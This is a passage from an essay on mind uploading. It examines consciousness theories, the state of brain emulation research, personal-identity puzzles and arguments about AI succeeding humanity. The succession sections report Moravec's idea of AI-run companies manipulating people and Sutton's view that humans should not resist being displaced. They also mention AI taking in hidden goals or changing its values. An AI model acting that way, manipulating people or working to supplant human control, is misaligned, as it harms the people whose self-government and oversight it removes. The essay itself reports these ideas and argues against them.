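Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, also implies that a simulated brain would lack the original's consciousness. The theory assumes that every experience has certain features, such as unity. For a physical system to have these features, according to the theory, its parts must affect one another so thoroughly that any division into separate pieces would lose some of the system's causes and effects. A number called Φ (phi) measures, roughly, how much of this causal structure is lost under the division that does the least damage. If some division does no damage, Φ is zero and the system as a whole isn't conscious. Φ is zero for any network in which signals travel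 only one way, however clever its output.

Φ depends on the physical hardware. Each transistor in a conventional processor influences only a few others, and a new program changes the signals without rewiring the chip. In 2024 Tononi, Graham Findlay and colleagues analysed a very small computer that exactly simulated a network of simple on-off units. The network formed a single integrated whole, but the computer split into fragments with little integration. By the same reasoning, a conventional computer that ran a perfect simulation of a brain would have almost no consciousness, even if it talked exactly like the original person. Chips physically wired like a brain could still be conscious. The theory therefore conflicts with Kurzweil's idea of people as software but allows for post-biological minds.

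The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that, under integrated information theory, a large, regular arrangement of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a system would be conscious, a consequence at least as odd as Chalmers's conscious clerk-and-paper system.

Experiments on people can test parts of Tononi's theory. When researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, its electrical response is complex in people who are awake or dreaming, and much simpler in dreamless sleep and under several anaesthetics. That fits the theory, but rival theories can explain it too. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a study of 256 people that tested predictions agreed in advance by supporters of Tononi's theory and of a competitor. The study did not find the sustained synchrony in the back of the cortex that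 was one of the main predictions of Tononi's theory, and some of the competitor's predictions also failed.

None of this directly tests the claim about computers. A large enough one-way network, with a Φ of zero, can do anything that a network with feedback does in a limited time. A machine's behaviour therefore cannot show whether the theory has classified it correctly. Support for the claim would have to come from how well the theory explains human brains.

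### Biological naturalism

Seth defends a version of biological naturalism in which only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He considers artificial consciousness unlikely on AI's current path, but more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. In his view, life need not be carbon-based.

His negative case is that brains, unlike computers, have no clean division between software and hardware. Engineers design computers so that the same program gives the same result on different machines, but brains evolved under no pressure to keep the two apart. Some neurons, for instance, appear to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals inside themselves, so their signalling is tied to their metabolism. Some brain processes are also continuous, and a digital computer can only approximate them.

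The positive case begins with the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. Many of these predictions concern the body's internal state and serve to keep it within the limits of survival. Seth suggests this is why emotions feel good or bad, whereas vision presents objects in space. Each cell also keeps itself alive by continually rebuilding its own parts. A computer doesn't produce its own parts, and nothing is at stake for it if it stops.

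The negative case shows that a replacement for a neuron would have to do far more than fire at the right moments, but not that consciousness depends on everything else a neuron does. Livers also have a complicated metabolism, presumably without being conscious. The positive case gives a reason life might matter, but Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If a robot could regulate its temperature, find its own energy and repair itself, Seth would have to say what else the robot would need to count as alive.

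Seth cites Searle's point that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. A contributor to the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. So whether a simulated brain is conscious depends on whether consciousness is more like addition or more like rain. Seth answers that only someone who already accepts computational functionalism can assume it is like addition. But the comparison with rain equally assumes that it isn't, so neither example settles the question.

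Seth identifies evidence that could help. Researchers can now measure whether a high-level description of a system predicts its future as well as a more detailed one. Software passes this test by design. If a description of the brain's neurons and their signals also passed, with the chemistry adding nothing to the prediction, silicon would look much more promising as a replacement. A failure would support his claim that the brain's workings are tied to its material, but would leave open whether consciousness is too. He also cites the biochemist Nick Lane, who proposes that anaesthetics remove consciousness by disrupting mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Evidence that anaesthetics work entirely by blocking signals between neurons would count strongly against Lane's proposal.

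### Thagard's argument from energy

The philosopher Paul Thagard made a more practical objection in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022). All real information processing uses energy, and the amount depends on the material doing it. A mind has to think fast enough to cope with the world on the energy it can get. Thagard concludes that no account of minds can ignore what they are made of.

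This objection seems to be mainly about energy use. One of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which Carlsmith estimates is probably enough to match a brain. If he is right, silicon needs about 35 times the brain's 20 watts. On his most cautious estimate, 10²¹ operations per second, matching a brain would take a million such chips and 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station.

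If each non-biological mind needed its own power station, such minds would be rare, but that is no reason to think they would feel nothing. More efficient chips also weaken the objection based on energy use. The objection would become much stronger if engineers found that some function essential to a mind, running at any useful speed, needs more power than a non-living machine could ever supply.

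### Pearce on binding

David Pearce, a British philosopher and co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, wants technology to transform human life but denies that digital computers will ever have minds. He argues from the unity of experience. When someone watches a red ball bounce, cells in different parts of the brain respond to its colour, shape and movement, yet the person sees one ball in one scene. Philosophers and neuroscientists call this joining of features binding.

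Pearce argues that separate neurons could never form a unified mind just by exchanging signals. Even if each neuron had a speck of experience, they would no more merge into a single mind than a crowd of people talking by telephone. A digital computer is also made of separate parts that exchange signals, so it has the same problem. Since our experience is unified, Pearce infers that the brain must do something else. He proposes that neurons enter quantum superpositions, in which they make up one physical state instead of many. On this view, the organisation that Chalmers describes isn't enough for a unified mind.

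Functionalists would reject the claim about signals. They can say that features are bound when a system can use them together, for example to catch the red ball, remember it and talk about it. Pearce would answer that this explains behaviour but not the felt unity. That is a fair challenge, but his analogy of a crowd on the telephone doesn't prove that no exchange of signals could unify experience.

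Physics makes Pearce's positive proposal hard to believe. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions of neurons would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, and perhaps far sooner. A nerve impulse takes about a thousandth of a second, ten billion times as long. Pearce accepts that superpositions are this brief and still suggests that experience consists of them, but he has yet to explain how they could match what people see.

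Pearce's proposal makes the unusually definite prediction that sensitive interference experiments on networks of living neurons should reveal superpositions whose structure matches the bound features of a perception. He says his theory would be false if they revealed only noise. Nobody has yet carried out such an experiment.

### What philosophers and consciousness researchers believe

In David Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness, but only 33% accepted or leaned towards it. Another 22% favoured dualism, and 13% identified conscious states with physical states of the brain. About 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, compared with 3% for AI systems that existed then.

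Consciousness researchers seem more open to the idea. Jolien Francken and colleagues surveyed 166 of them for a paper published in 2022, and about two-thirds answered "yes" or "probably yes" when asked whether machines could have consciousness, now or in the future. This supports Kurzweil less than it appears to, because the question covered machines of every kind. Searle, who thought people might one day build a conscious brain from different chemistry, could also have answered yes.

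## Copying a person out of the brain

Even if a computer can be conscious, a person can live on in one only if engineers copy their brain accurately enough to reproduce their memories and character. The copy must also be the same person, or at least someone whose future the original has reason to care about as their own.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is the field's founding technical analysis. It uses "emulation" for a model that works internally as the brain does, and "simulation" for one that only has to produce the same outward results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either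 recall the memory or report that it had none.

### From a preserved brain to a running model

The usual procedure has five steps, and it destroys the original brain.

1. Technicians preserve the brain. They pump a chemical fixative through its blood vessels, which locks the proteins in place before they decay.
2. Machines scan it. They cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Experts at a 2007 workshop that fed into Sandberg and Bostrom's analysis thought the images had to show details about 5 nanometres across, because the thinnest nerve fibres measure only about 50.
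3. Software turns the images into a model. It lines up the slices, follows each neuron from one slice to the next, and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People correct its mistakes. The software must also estimate how each cell and synapse behaves, which the images show only indirectly.
4. A computer runs the model, updating every cell and synapse a thousand times a second or more.
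5. Programmers give the model a real or virtual body and a world to live in. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this to be comparatively easy. A convincing world for all the senses would need only a tiny fraction of the computing that the brain model needs, though a new emulation might have to learn to use its unfamiliar body.

Sandberg and Bostrom, like Cannon, thought engineers could do all this without a theory of how the brain thinks. The engineers would still have an enormous amount to learn about the brain's parts and how each responds to its neighbours.

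The description of the parts also has to stop at some level of detail. A program can imitate an old computer chip by tracking its ones and zeros, because the motion of single electrons doesn't affect them. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without it. Turbulent rivers lack it because small eddies keep changing the large ones, so nobody can predict them from the large eddies alone. Most people at the workshop guessed that the right level for the brain lay somewhere between the firing of single neurons and the chemistry inside them, a range across which the computing needed rises about ten-million-fold. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of this century if electrical models of neurons are detailed enough.

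### What researchers have mapped

A complete wiring map, or connectome, exists only for very small animals. The table is based on figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, for about ten individuals | About 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% |
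| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete, for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1% |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples from patients |

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers have corrected the tracing of only a small fraction of those neurons. In the human sample, they have fully corrected the tracing of 104 of about 16,000 cells.

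Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a finished reconstruction cost $16,500 per neuron for the first worm, in 1986, and about $100 per neuron for recent zebrafish larvae. Over four decades, the cost has halved about every five years on average, much more slowly than the price of computing.

Mapping a whole mouse brain would still be a huge project. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take twenty electron microscopes about five years. Correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Newer software makes far fewer mistakes, and Zanichelli and colleagues say correction now costs about as much as imaging.

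A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. At the Wellcome Trust's price, the images alone would cost roughly $600–850 billion. If the price halved every five years, it would take about half a century to fall to $1 billion. AI could make the price fall much faster, as it already has for tracing.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Forty years after researchers published the worm's wiring, computer models can reproduce some of its behaviours, but nobody has convincingly emulated the whole worm. An electron microscope shows where cells touch, but little about which chemicals pass between them, which receptors respond, or how easily each cell fires. Neurons also release hundreds of known substances that spread through the tissue and change how whole circuits behave. Two brains with the same wiring diagram could therefore behave quite differently.

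Researchers try to fill the gaps by recording living neurons and adjusting the model until it matches the recordings. But many different settings can fit the same recordings, so researchers also need to switch neurons on and off and see what changes. Ideally, the wiring and the recordings would come from the same animal, but very few such datasets exist.

In large brains, recording neurons' activity is harder than mapping their structure. Mapping uses preserved tissue, which can be imaged for as long as necessary, while recording is limited by how much light, heat and probing a living brain can tolerate. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells to cover only a small part of mammal brains for the foreseeable future. They propose to learn from worms, flies and fish how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then apply those rules to mammals. Uploading a person would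 depend on the rules making very accurate predictions, because nobody would have recorded most of that person's neurons in life.

### The fly that a company said it had uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems (2026), a San Francisco start-up, announced a much bigger advance. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes the company's video, in which a virtual fly walks around a sandpit, looks for pieces of banana and stops to groom itself. Beside it, a cloud of moving dots represents its brain.

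According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. The brain model came from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Philip Shiu and colleagues, who combined a real fly's wiring with very simple model neurons. Their model correctly predicted which circuits control feeding and grooming. Eon's addition was the connection to a body, which it had not released when The Decoder reported the claim.

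Andregg claimed 91% behavioural accuracy, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), but independent neuroscientists were not convinced. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal thought the company's blog post was not enough to support its claims, and Alexander Bates of Harvard had expected a detailed account of the whole method. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the model controlled the legs, since it seemed to have no counterpart of a spinal cord. If it had none, something other than the fly's own wiring must have turned the brain's signals into steps.

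*The digital sphinx* tests how much a lifelike video proves. In its model, a simulated worm brain controls a simulated fly body and, with enough training, also produces convincing fly behaviour. Realistic behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model works as a fly's brain does. In *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, even Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, calls for careful definitions and agreed tests before anyone makes such claims.

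More demonstrations followed that September, after the Janelia research campus released a map of a male fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware. Programmers soon had fly brains playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that most of the demonstrations don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. In one, the system had learned a single music track and made little use of what it saw.

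Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a much better test in 2008. Researchers could train an animal, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation responds as the animal learned to. An emulation that passed would have carried over something specific to one individual, which is what uploading requires. No one has reported such a result for a fly or any other animal.

### Whether a preserved brain still holds its memories

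A person's memories would also have to survive preservation. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake up with their old memories. Long-term memories must therefore be stored in some lasting physical structure, though not necessarily one that researchers could read with a microscope.

The best current method of preservation dates from 2015, when Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy combined a fixative with antifreeze, so that a brain could be stored at −135 °C without ice damage. The Brain Preservation Foundation awarded them a prize in 2016 for keeping a rabbit brain's wiring intact, and another in 2018 for a pig brain. Tissue treated with the fixative cannot realistically be revived, so anyone who chooses this method is relying on a scan.

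In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie published a survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The respondents did not agree on which physical details matter. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that at least some memories could be read from a preserved brain's structure, and about the same chance that its structure would be enough to build an emulation.

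Two of the three authors work for organisations that preserve brains, which is a reason for some caution. Still, a 40% chance is too high to dismiss as fantasy, though far too low to count on. The same neuroscientists were pessimistic about timing, with median forecasts for emulation of about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* is more hopeful and puts human emulation "likely a few decades away".

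### Kurzweil's nanorobots

Kurzweil expected a quicker method that would not kill the patient. In his 2001 essay, he predicted that by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and scan it from inside.

Nobody has built such robots. Kurzweil's date for fully reverse-engineering the brain is 2029. To complete the human wiring map by the end of that year, researchers would have to double the mapped volume about twenty times, or once every two months.

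Sandberg and Bostrom thought the prospects for scanning a living brain were poor. In cats, each heartbeat moves brain tissue by more than a tenth of a millimetre. Because water molecules drift, magnetic resonance imaging can't show anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres, which is some 1,500 times too coarse. Tiny robots would avoid that limit, and Sandberg and Bostrom didn't rule them out, but the robots would have to send out their data. One proposed fibre network for this would take up 30 cubic centimetres, equal to about 41% of the volume of blood in the brain.

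### Kurzweil's puzzle about his sleeping copy

Suppose that engineers overcome all of this. Eon Systems promises that a successful upload "should feel like you". But a copy could feel like you and still be somebody else, as Kurzweil himself argues in *Who am I*, an essay that he reprinted in 2020:

1. The matter in his body changes within weeks, so he can't be that particular matter. What lasts is its pattern, just as the pattern of a stream around rocks lasts while the water flows past.
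2. Engineers will eventually be able to copy this pattern as accurately as they like.
3. Suppose they do so while he sleeps. The copy remembers being Kurzweil, but Kurzweil wakes up in his own bed and may not even know that the copy exists. The copy is therefore not him.
4. If the engineers now destroy the original, he dies, even if nobody else notices.
5. Gradual replacement also ends with a new Kurzweil and no old one. It must therefore kill him too.
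6. But his body already replaces its own matter all the time. Is he constantly giving way to someone who only seems like him?

Kurzweil leaves the question open in the essay. The fifth step is the weakest, because two processes can end in the same state without preserving the same thing. A choir that replaces its singers one by one over a century is still the same choir. If it disbands and other people start one with the same name and songs, that is a new choir, even though it may look identical. Kurzweil would need to show that this distinction doesn't apply to people.

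The first step is also overstated. In 2006 Ratan Bhardwaj and colleagues used traces of carbon from nuclear bomb tests to date neurons in the human cortex, and found that they were as old as the person. The DNA in those cells stays largely the same for life, so someone who thinks that people are their brains could point to some matter that lasts. But most of the brain's molecules are replaced over time, so the puzzle remains for anyone unwilling to say that survival depends on the small amount of DNA that lasts.

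### What makes someone the same person

In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil concluded that a person is a continuing pattern of information. Moravec had defended a similar view in *Mind Children*. The main difficulty with this view is that a pattern can exist twice. If the sleeper and the copy are both the person who went to bed, they must be the same person as each other. Yet they can be in different cities, and one can die while the other lives.

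The philosopher Robert Nozick avoided this by proposing that you are whichever later being continues you most closely, provided it is close enough. The waking Kurzweil is then Kurzweil because he continues the original more closely than the copy does, but the copy would be Kurzweil if the scan destroyed the original. The drawback is that your survival can depend on events that have nothing to do with you. Whether an upload in one building was you would depend on whether your old body had died in another.

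Others hold that a person is a living organism. Eric Olson, the best-known defender of this view, can easily answer Kurzweil's last question, because an organism stays alive by replacing its own matter. On this view, nobody could become a computer, because a computer isn't alive. But if surgeons moved your brain to a new body, most people think you would go with it, although your old organism would stay behind. Tying identity to the living brain avoids this objection but leaves open how much of the brain can be replaced with chips.

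Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that survival doesn't require identity. He imagined surgeons putting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. If only one half had survived, he would have lived on as that person. It would be strange if both transplants succeeding were as bad as death. Yet he can't be identical to both people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Parfit concluded that what matters is the continuity of memory, intention and character, and that this can hold between one person and two successors.

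His argument is strong because it doesn't depend on computers. Many people still feel it leaves out what they care about, whether they will be there to have the experiences. Parfit replied that once we know all the facts about the brains and memories, there is no further fact about who is "really" there. That is hard to believe about oneself, but his critics have struggled to say what the further fact would be.

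Michael Cerullo proposed a bolder answer in *Uploading and Branching Identity* (2015). He thinks that a person's consciousness can continue along several branches, so a copied person lives on as both the original and the copy. To be consistent, he has to give up the ordinary idea that one person can't become two. He also has to explain why the sleeping Kurzweil feels no connection with his copy. He can answer that neither branch should expect to feel the other, since they share only the memories from before the copying.

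The table assumes that the upload is conscious and has all the original's memories.

| View | Copy made while you sleep | Scan that destroys the brain | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are an organism (Olson) | You are the original | You die | You die |
| You are your closest continuer (Nozick) | You are the original | You survive | You survive |
| You can branch (Cerullo) | You continue as both | You survive | You survive |
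| Identity is not what matters (Parfit) | Both have what matters | About as good as survival | About as good as survival |

### Replacing the brain a little at a time

Chalmers's article on the singularity presents two opposing arguments about uploading. The pessimistic one resembles Kurzweil's third and fourth steps. In the optimistic one, surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain with equivalent circuits every month. After one month he is surely the same man. If the same is true of every later month, he is still the same man after a hundred, when no living brain tissue remains. The process could be sped up until the hundred steps take hours, then seconds. It is hard to see why the speed should matter, but at the limit the process is a scan that destroys the brain at once. Chalmers found neither argument conclusive, but he was "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival,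 and said he would choose it if he had to upload.

Sandberg and Bostrom note that a chain of harmless-looking steps doesn't prove survival. Parfit described a series of cases that turns one person into another a few cells at a time. No single step seems fatal, but the person at the end is clearly someone else. Chalmers could reply that memories and character change along Parfit's series but stay the same in gradual uploading. This reply works if memories and character make the person, but not if the living brain does.

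Gradual replacement doesn't entirely avoid duplication either. If the surgeon keeps every neuron, revives them all and reassembles the old brain, there are again two candidates for being the original person, and the one with the reassembled brain has a very good claim. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who both support uploading, argued in 2015 that people have no good reason to prefer gradual replacement to a scan and a copy.

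Susan Schneider draws a different conclusion from duplication. In *Artificial You* (2019), she discusses a novel in which a man with a brain tumour has his mind scanned into an artificial body, then discovers that he is still in the old one. She argues that people, like other physical things, follow a continuous path through space, whereas an upload's pattern would jump from a skull to a computer. Someone who thinks a person is a pattern could also require continuity, but that would rule out the usual kind of uploading. She also objects to calling a person software, because a program is abstract, like an equation, and a person is not. Kurzweil could answer that he means a program as it runs on a particular machine, but he would still have to explain when a run on a second machine counts as the same run.

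In *Mind Uploading* (2014), a reply to Chalmers, Massimo Pigliucci relies mainly on the claim that consciousness is a biological process, but he also raises an objection about identity. If a science-fiction transporter failed to destroy the traveller, there would plainly be two people. He infers that a working transporter kills the traveller and makes a duplicate, and that uploading would do the same. This is persuasive against anyone who claims that the copy is the same person, but not against Parfit, who agrees that the two are distinct and denies that this makes the process as bad as death.

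Gradual replacement is the method that worries philosophers least, but it is also the hardest to build. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that it would need devices that scan a living, changing brain while connecting seamlessly to its remaining cells. They expect the first emulations to come from destroyed brains, because anyone with such devices could more easily take a brain apart and scan it.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation is death, and 27% towards the view that the person survives. They were much more evenly divided about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, with 40% for death and 35% for survival. Both procedures make a copy, but the teletransporter's copy has a living brain, so the greater pessimism about uploading probably comes partly from doubts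 that an emulation would be conscious at all.

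## Whether minds should leave biology behind

Even if an upload would be conscious and the same person as before, uploading might still be a bad exchange. Premise 7 is that the change would be good, and its supporters usually begin with what a machine could do that a brain can't.

### Five claimed advantages

The claim that post-biological minds could think faster has a firm basis in physics. Signals in a computer travel about a million times as fast as those in a nerve fibre, and a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. But running a mind faster takes more hardware. If one H100 chip could run a brain in real time, which is roughly what Carlsmith's estimate implies, running it a thousand times faster would take at least a thousand chips and 700 kilowatts. Such a mind would experience a year in under nine hours, and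 a ten-second sentence from a friend with an ordinary brain would seem to last nearly three hours.

A company can already train one AI system and run copies of it on thousands of computers. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, adds that a machine can pass everything it knows to the next generation, while every human child has to start again. An uploaded person would gain less from copying. Engineers could copy the whole person, but they couldn't simply transfer a pianist's skill to someone else, because it depends on the wiring of one particular brain. The AI researcher Richard Sutton warned in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if a mind sends out copies of itself to learn and then absorbs what they bring back, it could take in hidden goals that change it.

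Backups protect knowledge very well, but they protect people only if a restored copy is the same person. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) notes that copying or retraining an AI system raises the same question of identity. A thief could also steal a stored mind and run it.

Self-modification is the least proven of the five. Shapiro (2026) explains in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that the physicist Max Tegmark calls it the mark of "Life 3.0". Insects can change only by evolving, people can also learn, and a machine could redesign both its software and its hardware. But a machine that could rewrite every part of its mind might not know which changes would improve it. If it changed its values by mistake, it might no longer want to change them back.

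Machines endure space better than people do. They need no air or food, and the Voyager 1 probe, launched in 1977, kept transmitting for more than 45 years. At its speed, a trip to the nearest star would take about 75,000 years. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people who argue about AI risk, found four speakers who hoped that AI would carry life from Earth where fragile humans can't go. But radiation damages chips too, so space engineers often use old, slow ones. The Perseverance Mars rover's main processor is based on a 1990s design. A mind built to last in space might have to give up much of its computing speed.

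These advantages could make non-biological minds more capable. Whether that makes them better off depends on what they want and who controls them.

### Merger, succession and coexistence

Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. He argues in *The Singularity Is Near* that the resulting civilisation will still be human, because "human" doesn't imply "biological". He defines our species by its continual reaching beyond its limits. This definition is too generous. An AI that explored the galaxy and remembered nothing about people would also meet it, and few of us would feel that we had survived in that AI. A merged person would also be almost entirely machine, since the original brain would contribute only about a millionth of the total if their intelligence grew a millionfold, as Kurzweil expects by 2045.

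Moravec expects artificial descendants to succeed us. In *Mind Children* he wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but the plan he details in *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) is surprisingly gentle. Voters tax fully automated companies and pay everyone a pension, with a retirement age that falls gradually towards birth. Robots cannot vote. People may improve their biology within limits, but anyone who wants to become a machine must give up their legal standing as a human and leave Earth, with a payment large enough to start a home in space. Under this plan, "original-model" humans live comfortably on Earth while their successors inherit the universe.

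In Moravec's plan for Earth, biological people and other minds therefore coexist. The plan requires people, who would do no work, to control companies far more intelligent than themselves. Moravec would build laws into the companies' software, but he also expects the companies to study their customers closely enough to manipulate them "like adults redirecting toddlers". He has few qualms about keeping superior minds in bondage, because engineers can build a robot to enjoy its role. If premise 5 is true and such robots are conscious, their bondage needs a much better defence.

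| Future | Who has power | What happens to biological people | Claims about minds it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | People who have become largely machine | They convert or fall behind | Machines can be conscious, and people can survive the change |
| Succession | Artificial descendants | They retire, dwindle or die out | Machines can be conscious, if their lives are to have value |
| Coexistence | Humans, machines or both | They carry on | None |

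Many people who work on AI now treat coexistence under machine rule as a good result. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who saw no alternative to permanent rule by a superintelligence. He hoped it would be benevolent and preferred its rule to everyone dying. Teslo objects that this leaves people little room to govern themselves. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that a superintelligence would keep humans because they are useful to it. That might be true at first, but the robots Moravec describes do every job better than people can. Once such robots exist, a machine that keeps people only for their usefulness has no reason to keep them.

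### Sutton's argument for succession

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, is the most distinguished present defender of succession. He gave Patel a four-part argument that it is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation directs humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
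3. They won't stop at human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things gain resources and power.

The first step is true but proves less than Sutton needs, because countries without a common government have still agreed to ban particular technologies. The last step is doubtful in general, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries, but it is more convincing when the gap in intelligence is very large, like the one between people and chimpanzees. Even if all four steps hold, the conclusion covers "AI-enabled, augmented humans" as well as AI, so the argument doesn't show whether people will merge with AI or be succeeded by it.

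Sutton then encourages people to welcome the change. He sees four stages in the universe: dust, stars, life-bearing planets, and now designed beings. He calls people and animals replicators because they can make more of themselves without understanding how they work, whereas in his view we design AI and understand it. But current language models also fit his definition of a replicator, since engineers can copy them in minutes without being able to explain most of what happens inside them.

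Sutton also thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. Patel replied that kinship wouldn't be enough, since the Nazis were human and we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He suggested treating AI the way good parents treat children, teaching them sound values without imposing a fixed plan for their lives. Sutton doubted that people share any universal values to teach, but he agreed that change should be voluntary.

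That last point is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If succession is inevitable because nobody can stop it, it will be imposed on people who object. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a starker statement from Sutton, that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, we should let it.

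His comparison leaves out the option of creating AI minds while humans continue to exist. To justify human extinction, he would have to show that people's continued existence does the universe more harm than good. The argument also assumes that machines can be conscious, and nobody yet knows whether they can.

Samuel considers the view highly influential, and mentions effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, whose founder says it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Attendance at a private event is weak evidence of how many people agree. Faggella himself told one critical speaker that the speaker was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also describes succession ideas as gaining ground, but notes that some supporters firmly oppose harming people. In *The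 Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit asks why the idea spreads, whether or not it is true, but explaining its spread can't show that it is false.

Some prominent people's positions are unclear. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts that in June 2025 the investor Peter Thiel hesitated at length when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, then said yes. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us. Two months later, Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) quoted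 him as wanting a future in which humanity and AI both flourish.

Sam Altman used the same image in 2017 to argue for merger. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes his view that people can be the bootloader and then fade away, or can "figure out what a successful merge looks like". Émile Torres, a philosopher who opposes both outcomes, thinks the difference matters less than it seems. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many critics of succession still want posthumans to take over, as long as they are transformed versions of people. Biological humanity could disappear either way. But a merger that some people choose and others refuse isn't an extinction, so much depends on whether those who refuse can go on living as they wish.

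### Dick's post-biological universe

Steven Dick, an astronomer and historian who became NASA's chief historian, argued in 2003 that most intelligence in the universe has probably already left biology behind, if there is any besides ours. His argument has three premises:

1. Stars like the Sun are old enough for some civilisations to have started billions of years before ours.
2. A technological civilisation can last much longer than the century or so that ours had lasted.
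3. Culture changes far faster than biology, and over long periods it produces minds beyond biological ones.

He supports the third premise with the Intelligence Principle, the idea that societies will improve intelligence whenever they can, because those that don't will lose out to those that do. He estimates from Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts that a civilisation stays biological for about a thousand years after it invents computers. If civilisations last a billion years, each is biological for a millionth of its life, so only one in a million would be biological at any given time.

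The share of civilisations that are post-biological depends almost entirely on how long civilisations last. If they typically last 10,000 years, one in ten is still biological. If they destroy themselves within a few centuries, none gets past human-machine hybrids. Ours is the only civilisation anyone has observed, so there is little evidence about how long they typically last. Dick's Intelligence Principle, which holds that societies will improve intelligence if they can, is uncertain too, since people sometimes stop improving a technology, as they did with the top speed of aircraft. Dick could reply that over a thousand years, only one society needs to choose to become post-biological. That reply works only if the choice gives that society enough power to overtake all the others, and if it couldn't get the same advantage by using AI as a tool.

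Dick admits that the argument lacks "deductive rigour". He also distinguishes predicting this future from approving of it. He writes that immortal machines would have the capacity for great good or evil, and that how they used their intelligence would remain a question of values.

### From "next" to "good"

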